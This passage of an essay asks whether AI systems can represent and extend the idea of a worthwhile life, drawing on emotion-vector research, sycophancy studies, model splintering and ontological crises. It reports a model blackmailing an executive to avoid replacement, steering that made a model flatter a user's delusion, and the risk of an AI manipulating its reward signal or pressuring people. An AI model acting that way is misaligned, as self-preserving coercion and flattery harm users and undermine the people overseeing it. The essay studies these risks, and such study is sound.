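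Sofroniew and colleagues instead changed a single number in a user's message. The user feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, but only in the later stages of processing, after the model had combined the number with its context. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger and not to the user's words or mood. That is promising for W, because a life can be going badly without the person noticing. It also means that we can't simply use such a vector to measure a person's feelings.

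The model can track different people's emotions separately. When a text gave two people different emotions, a later reference to either person reactivated the vector for that person's emotion. But W requires a lasting record, since the parent's life is still worthwhile while she sleeps or talks about the weather. The researchers looked for a lasting representation of a speaker's emotional state by training a classifier on invented conversations, including some in which the speaker hid an emotion. It identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented conversations. The model may still work out a person's state when needed by looking back at earlier text.

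### Turning an emotion up

Finding information about emotions inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about classifiers like Keeman's. To test whether the model uses it, researchers see what changes when they add an emotion vector to the activations while the model is writing, which they call *steering*.

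Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% when they strengthened the "desperate" vector, and in none when they strengthened "calm". *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also works in models as small as 124 million parameters. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that it works across languages, though less well in Hindi.

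Other steering experiments relate more directly to people's well-being. Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made Claude more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. Weakening them made it harsher. For example, one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Normally, Claude politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" strengthened, it told the user they might be painting "with extraordinary intuition" and called this a gift.

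These experiments show that emotion vectors affect what a model writes and does, including how it treats the people it talks to, but not that the model uses the vectors to judge whether someone's life is going well. Even a perfect reading of emotions would be no more informative about W than the pleasure scanner, which gave the man on the drip a very high score.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

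The survey studies treat people's own reports of their satisfaction as the correct answers. A perfect predictor would therefore give a high score to the man whose family lies to him, whether or not his life is worthwhile. Pataranutaporn and colleagues allow that a model's estimate might occasionally be closer to the truth than a mistaken report, but a test that counts every difference from the report as an error can't detect those cases.

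These tests also can't easily distinguish W from a similar measure. Suppose W and reported satisfaction differ by five points for 2% of people and agree for everyone else. The average difference is 0.1 points, far smaller than even the best method's error of 1.37 points. Good predictions for ordinary people therefore show that a model has learned a lot about what usually makes lives go well, but not whether it has learned W, reported satisfaction or something else close to both.

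When people rate how much they like an AI's answers, they may not be rating the answers' quality alone. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that ratings can favour answers that agree with the rater even when those answers are no more truthful. Ratings can also differ when the answers are similar. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who chose to talk to an AI rated its empathy more highly than people who chose a human but got an AI, although a language model that graded the AI's replies found no difference in empathy between the two groups.

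*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares what people choose with how it may harm them. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from random picking. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the paper's other experiments, sycophantic AI made talking with other people feel harder and less satisfying.

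Feelings about conversations are only a small part of a worthwhile life, so the experiments don't show that sycophantic AI made anyone's life worse overall. But they show that a developer who trains an AI on users' choices could reward it for weakening those users' friendships. Asking users better questions might help a little, since people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The developer would still have to follow people's lives after the conversation to find out whether the advice helped them.

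## Would the meaning stay fixed in situations no human has met?

The people in all these studies lead ordinary lives. A much more powerful AI that promoted worthwhile lives would also have to judge kinds of life that have never existed, partly because it could create them. *Value generalisation theory of change*, a 2026 post by Armstrong, mentions imperfect software copies of people, hive minds, mixtures of humans and language models, and human-like minds built with inhuman preferences. The AI might also come to describe the world in terms that don't mention people, such as quantum fields.

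Like Soares, the post argues that an AI searching for the highest score will end up among strange cases, where the score is most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI's version of W badly overrates one kind of life in a million. A doctor who meets a few thousand patients will probably never notice the error. An AI that compares a billion kinds of life will find about a thousand overrated ones, and they may well take the top places in its ranking.

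### Features that come apart

Armstrong uses the term *web of connotations* for the features that usually go with a word, as kindness and loyalty go with "good person". People seldom list these features because they seldom have to choose between them. Similarly, people at a football match don't usually wonder what football is, although the rules don't cover a match on Mars between players who have jetpacks and can clone themselves in under ten seconds.

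Some words may have no good definition beyond the familiar cases. The word "natural" applies to an oak tree and not to an aircraft carrier. A cow that genetic engineers designed seems artificial, and an identical cow that evolved in the wild seems natural. If farmers produced the same cow by selective breeding, people could reasonably call it either.

You can extend a word to new cases by making a single feature precise, or by keeping as many of the associated features as possible. For "good", the single feature might be raising total well-being. To compare the two approaches, Armstrong imagines leaving an elderly relative with a "good" AI. If the AI aims only to raise total well-being, it will look after your relative only when that raises the total, and it might kill them if this helped other people enough. If it has also kept loyalty, kindness and the other features of "good", it will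 behave much as a good person would. Armstrong thinks the second approach is much harder to formalise but makes an AI's behaviour easier to predict, because it probably preserves features that nobody thought to write down.

We can try both approaches on a hard case for W. A company has scanned the brain of a woman called Mira and runs the scan as software. She lives in a simulated town with other uploaded people, works as a translator and is usually cheerful. Every night, the company deletes her memories of whatever upset her that day.

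| Feature of most worthwhile lives | Does Mira's life have it? |
|---|---|
| She feels good on most days | yes |
| She has friends | yes, though she forgets their quarrels |
| She does work that she values | yes |
| She has a living human body | no |
| She remembers the important things that happen to her | only the pleasant ones |
| She learns from painful mistakes | no |
| She can find out what is wrong with her life and change it | hardly at all |

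An AI that had reduced W to pleasure would count Mira's life as worthwhile and might delete even more of her memories. An AI that had reduced W to the health of a living human body would ignore her, and might switch her off to save electricity. An AI that tried to keep the whole web could not tell clearly from the table whether her life was worthwhile, but it could see how to improve it. If the company stopped the deletions, Mira would regain her memory, her ability to learn and some control over her life, and would lose only some of her cheerfulness.

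The broad approach still requires the AI to weigh the features, and ordinary lives give little information about the weights. Suppose that pleasure p and memory m are each 0 or 1, and that W is

w × p + (1 − w) × m

If p and m were always equal in ordinary lives, W would be the same for every weight w. For Mira, p is 1 and m is 0, so her score is w. People could therefore agree about every life they had encountered and still give Mira any score from 0 to 1. In some real lives p and m do differ, as when a cheerful person has dementia, but few real lives help us judge deliberate nightly deletions.

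Cases like Mira's could also distinguish W from its near-copy, which excludes anyone whose memories a machine has rewritten. The near-copy definitely doesn't apply to her, but it is unclear whether W does, so the near-copy is no longer obviously a mistake.

Some features are easy to miss because every example has them. An AI that had learned to distinguish happy humans from sad ones might replace everybody with humanoid robots, because neither group of examples included robots. Armstrong has suggested penalising an AI for departing from features that all its examples share. But a strict penalty would rule out almost everything, because the date is also a feature, and every life after the end of training has a new one. Designers would therefore have to choose which features may change, including whether a life like Mira's needs a body, before anyone had met her.

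### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

An AI can face the same problem even if the world doesn't change, when it replaces the model its designers used to state its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model.

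De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. The translation φ may be uncertain, so it gives each new state a set of probabilities over old states. The agent then values a new state x by averaging:

new value of x = sum over old states s of (probability of s given x) × (old value of s)

To find φ, the agent also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, from old states to new ones. It chooses the pair of translations with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, the prediction should nearly match the one the new model gives directly. Both models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. The mismatch between the models doesn't depend on the names of their states. De Blanc measures it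 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program found several possible translations of the new squares into the old ones, and the best from ten runs matched the two ends correctly. It matched the new second square to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the middle square to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end.

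The goal of standing on the old third square is less clear. With the same numbers, the new fourth square would have a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so an agent with this goal would go to the fourth square, although someone who wanted to be two steps from the left end would choose the middle one.

The method doesn't mix up left and right because the agent keeps the same sensors and movements throughout, which serve the same purpose as grounding did against Putnam's swap. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of its own sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate the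 signal.

The method has two further weaknesses for W. Because the new value is an average of old values, no new state can score higher than the best old one, so an AI whose first model contained only present-day lives could never recognise a life as better than all of them. The translation also can't capture distinctions that were missing from the old model. If that model had no uploads, the method would probably translate Mira as a cheerful, forgetful woman, since the two would answer most questions alike. Mira would then get that woman's score, although nobody deletes the woman's memories.

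### How many ways can a concept continue?

Armstrong calls the general problem *model splintering*. It happens when the concepts used to state a goal break down in a new situation or a new model. He hopes to solve it through *concept extrapolation*, which means extending those concepts sensibly. In his formal version, a goal splinters if it has no natural extension to the new model, or if it has several that disagree. If extensions didn't have to be natural, nearly every goal would splinter constantly, because one could always invent an extension that makes an exception for a single object. He suggests that a natural extension is one with a simple definition, which brings back the earlier difficulty about simplicity and the choice of language.

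In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that some concepts have only one right extension and others do not. A repainted car is still a car, and inertial mass had only one real successor after Einstein. The old idea of temperature has two, the physical quantity and the feeling of heat. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond survived. He thinks physics may be misleadingly easy because its underlying laws turned out to be simple, and old concepts were often approximations to them. No comparable laws are known for human values.

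Armstrong's favourite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote that phrase didn't intend this result, but the path is fairly direct. Armstrong thinks legal equality successfully distils many inconsistent feelings about fairness, and that if people discarded it and started again from those feelings, they might end up with something else. So W might have several good extensions, and which one people adopted could depend on whether they first met uploads, hive minds or something nobody has thought of.

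*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested concept extrapolation on a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and gave the agent no more rewards. They used ACE on unlabelled pictures from 50 of the new levels to produce two candidate goals, which matched getting the coin and going right. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each goal and picked the correct goal.

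| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: keep moving right, with some jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person picked the goal | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent got the coin mostly by running into it. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. ACE did better but still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The test was also easy in one respect, because anyone looking at the two pictures can tell which goal the designers meant. If the pictures showed Mira with and without her bad memories, the person might not know which to pick.

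Armstrong says in the interview that choosing between possible goals is the smaller problem, because once an AI is deciding between happy people and videos of happy people, the right goal is already on its list and most of the problem is solved. That seems correct for videos but less convincing for Mira, since an AI could list every plausible view of her life without the list settling which one to act on.

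### What became of the programme

According to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, the company launched in February 2022 to use this approach to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar disasters from AI. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong quoted the founders' belief that extending values to new contexts was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". The company's published results since then are mainly the ones on pictures, short texts and this game.

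In 2026, Armstrong restated the idea as "value generalisation". The stated aim of the series of posts *Value Generalisation Program* is to keep AIs aligned in situations that neither they nor humans have met. The second post, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), divides the work into three parts: noticing that a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values, finding the relevant features, and reaching a good decision. It also explains why extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts. Biologists could drop the idea of a life force when it stopped being useful, but an AI told to prevent suffering can't drop the idea of suffering, even if its best model of the world has no use for it.

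The post predicts that success would also make AI systems more capable in general, and proposes that an independent ethics board own the resulting inventions so it could block dangerous uses. Readers of *Value generalisation 2*, another post in the series, asked what the research would involve and how anyone could check that an AI had extended human values correctly. Armstrong declined to share all the details but replied that a good theory of generalisation would let researchers test this and, to some extent, prove it. He hopes the research will produce such a theory, but none exists yet.

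Armstrong also believes that language models lack the human ability to generalise to new situations. One reader replied that people overestimate how far behind humans the models are. The recent mathematical proofs by AI systems support the reader's view, but Armstrong says the project doesn't depend on his being right about this. If AI systems do learn to generalise well about facts, he thinks the work on values becomes more urgent.

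### Humans who serve ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that human concepts could guide an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could imagine, so Conitzer uses an analogy. His *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* contains seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants, each under different rules.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
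|---|---|
| Familiar jobs, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease destroys the colonies, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| Study freely, but act as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Tell the ants what they learn, without intervening | The ants can understand where food is, but not what an infection is |
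| Act on what they learn, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not develop an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They settle other planets to protect the ants, who must stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood everything | A divided council decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

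Conitzer asks what it would take to serve the ants by the ants' own concepts, not whether humans would be willing to do it. Rules that limit the humans to familiar actions also forbid the actions that would help most. The council has more freedom, but it has to guess what ants would think about space travel, and an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following a human theory of what is good for ants.

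One reply is that the gap between people and AI may never be so large, because people can extend their understanding through language, culture and help from AI. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible, but suspects that something important lies permanently beyond us. He cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively after a century. This is weak evidence about W, because people can judge a result without understanding the method behind it. For example, a patient who knows nothing about fungi can still tell that she would rather be cured.

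The ants in the story also presumably have no general idea of a life going well, whereas people have applied that idea to lives their ancestors couldn't have imagined. So the analogy seems weakest where the AI cures diseases or prevents accidents by strange means, and strongest where the resulting life is itself strange. A person might understand every sentence in a description of a hive mind and still have no idea whether it would be good to be part of one.

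Conitzer thinks many current alignment methods suit less extreme kinds of AI, which could still be dangerous, and he doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless. He also points out that if there are objective moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them without our help, though people might not like what it found.

### The cost of caution

A cautious AI would act only when an action passed under every acceptable reading of W. This works well for familiar problems such as infections and loneliness, but the number of acceptable readings grows as situations become stranger. Suppose a beneficial action has a 90% chance of passing under each reading, independently of the others. With two readings, the AI would take 81% of beneficial actions, but with twenty it would take only 12%.

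The AI could instead pursue a mixture of the readings, as one version of the CoinRun agent did with some success. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that mixing fails when two readings are exact opposites. Suppose that under one reading, more money in a bank account is always better, while under the other, more money is worse once the list of all Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. Beyond that length, the two readings average to zero, so the AI has no reason to do anything.

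Armstrong replied that nothing in human preferences suggests such a reversal, and that people would reject it if asked. That is a good reason to ignore Bitcoin, but it doesn't help with Mira, because there are reasons to think that deleting memories changes the value of a life.

A cautious AI could also avoid creating the hard cases. Armstrong mentions this possibility for legal equality, which would be much less clear if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. To avoid having to decide about uploads, an AI would have to create none itself and stop everyone else from creating them. That could require a great deal of power, and people might miss some excellent lives. Once Mira exists, it is too late for this kind of caution, because continuing the deletions, stopping them and switching her off are all controversial, and the AI has to do one of them.

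### Asking people, now or later

When the readings disagree, the AI could ask people. A single answer was enough in the video game. But people need a description of the situation before they can answer, and somebody has to decide what to include. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate, but it wouldn't help people answer. *Value generalisation theory of change* asks, for example, whether an AI should mention the suffering of insects, and what it should do if it has already concluded that insects don't suffer.

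*Value generalisation 2* shows how a description can mislead without containing a false sentence. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Claude a version of this story in which one listener grabs another by the neck and argues that he isn't really human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude defended the victim's humanity and mentioned Diogenes, but didn't consider that the victim might be a chicken. People could make the same mistake about Mira if the AI told them only that she was cheerful, employed and popular.

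It is also hard to say when an answer is freely given. A threat with a gun is coercion, but "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" puts even more pressure on a parent, and we would want the AI to say it if it were true and the AI had not caused or allowed the danger. Mira's answer would depend on the time of day. In the evening, after a quarrel, she might beg the company to delete the memory or to let her keep it. By morning she would have no complaint. Armstrong himself describes asking a human as a stopgap for present systems.

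The AI could also leave the hard cases open and let later generations settle them, as they did with equality. This avoids freezing today's opinions, and it seems the most attractive reply when a decision can wait. The AI would need a temporary rule for decisions that can't. It would also influence the people who eventually decided. *Value generalisation theory of change* warns that an AI aligned with our present preferences might have no objection to pressuring us in ways that we don't yet recognise as pressure.

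Somebody must also decide who the later judges are. If the company made ten billion copies of Mira, the copies could outvote everyone else on whether a life like hers is worthwhile. Before deciding whether to let them vote, people would have to decide whether the copies count as human, which is part of what they wanted the vote to settle.
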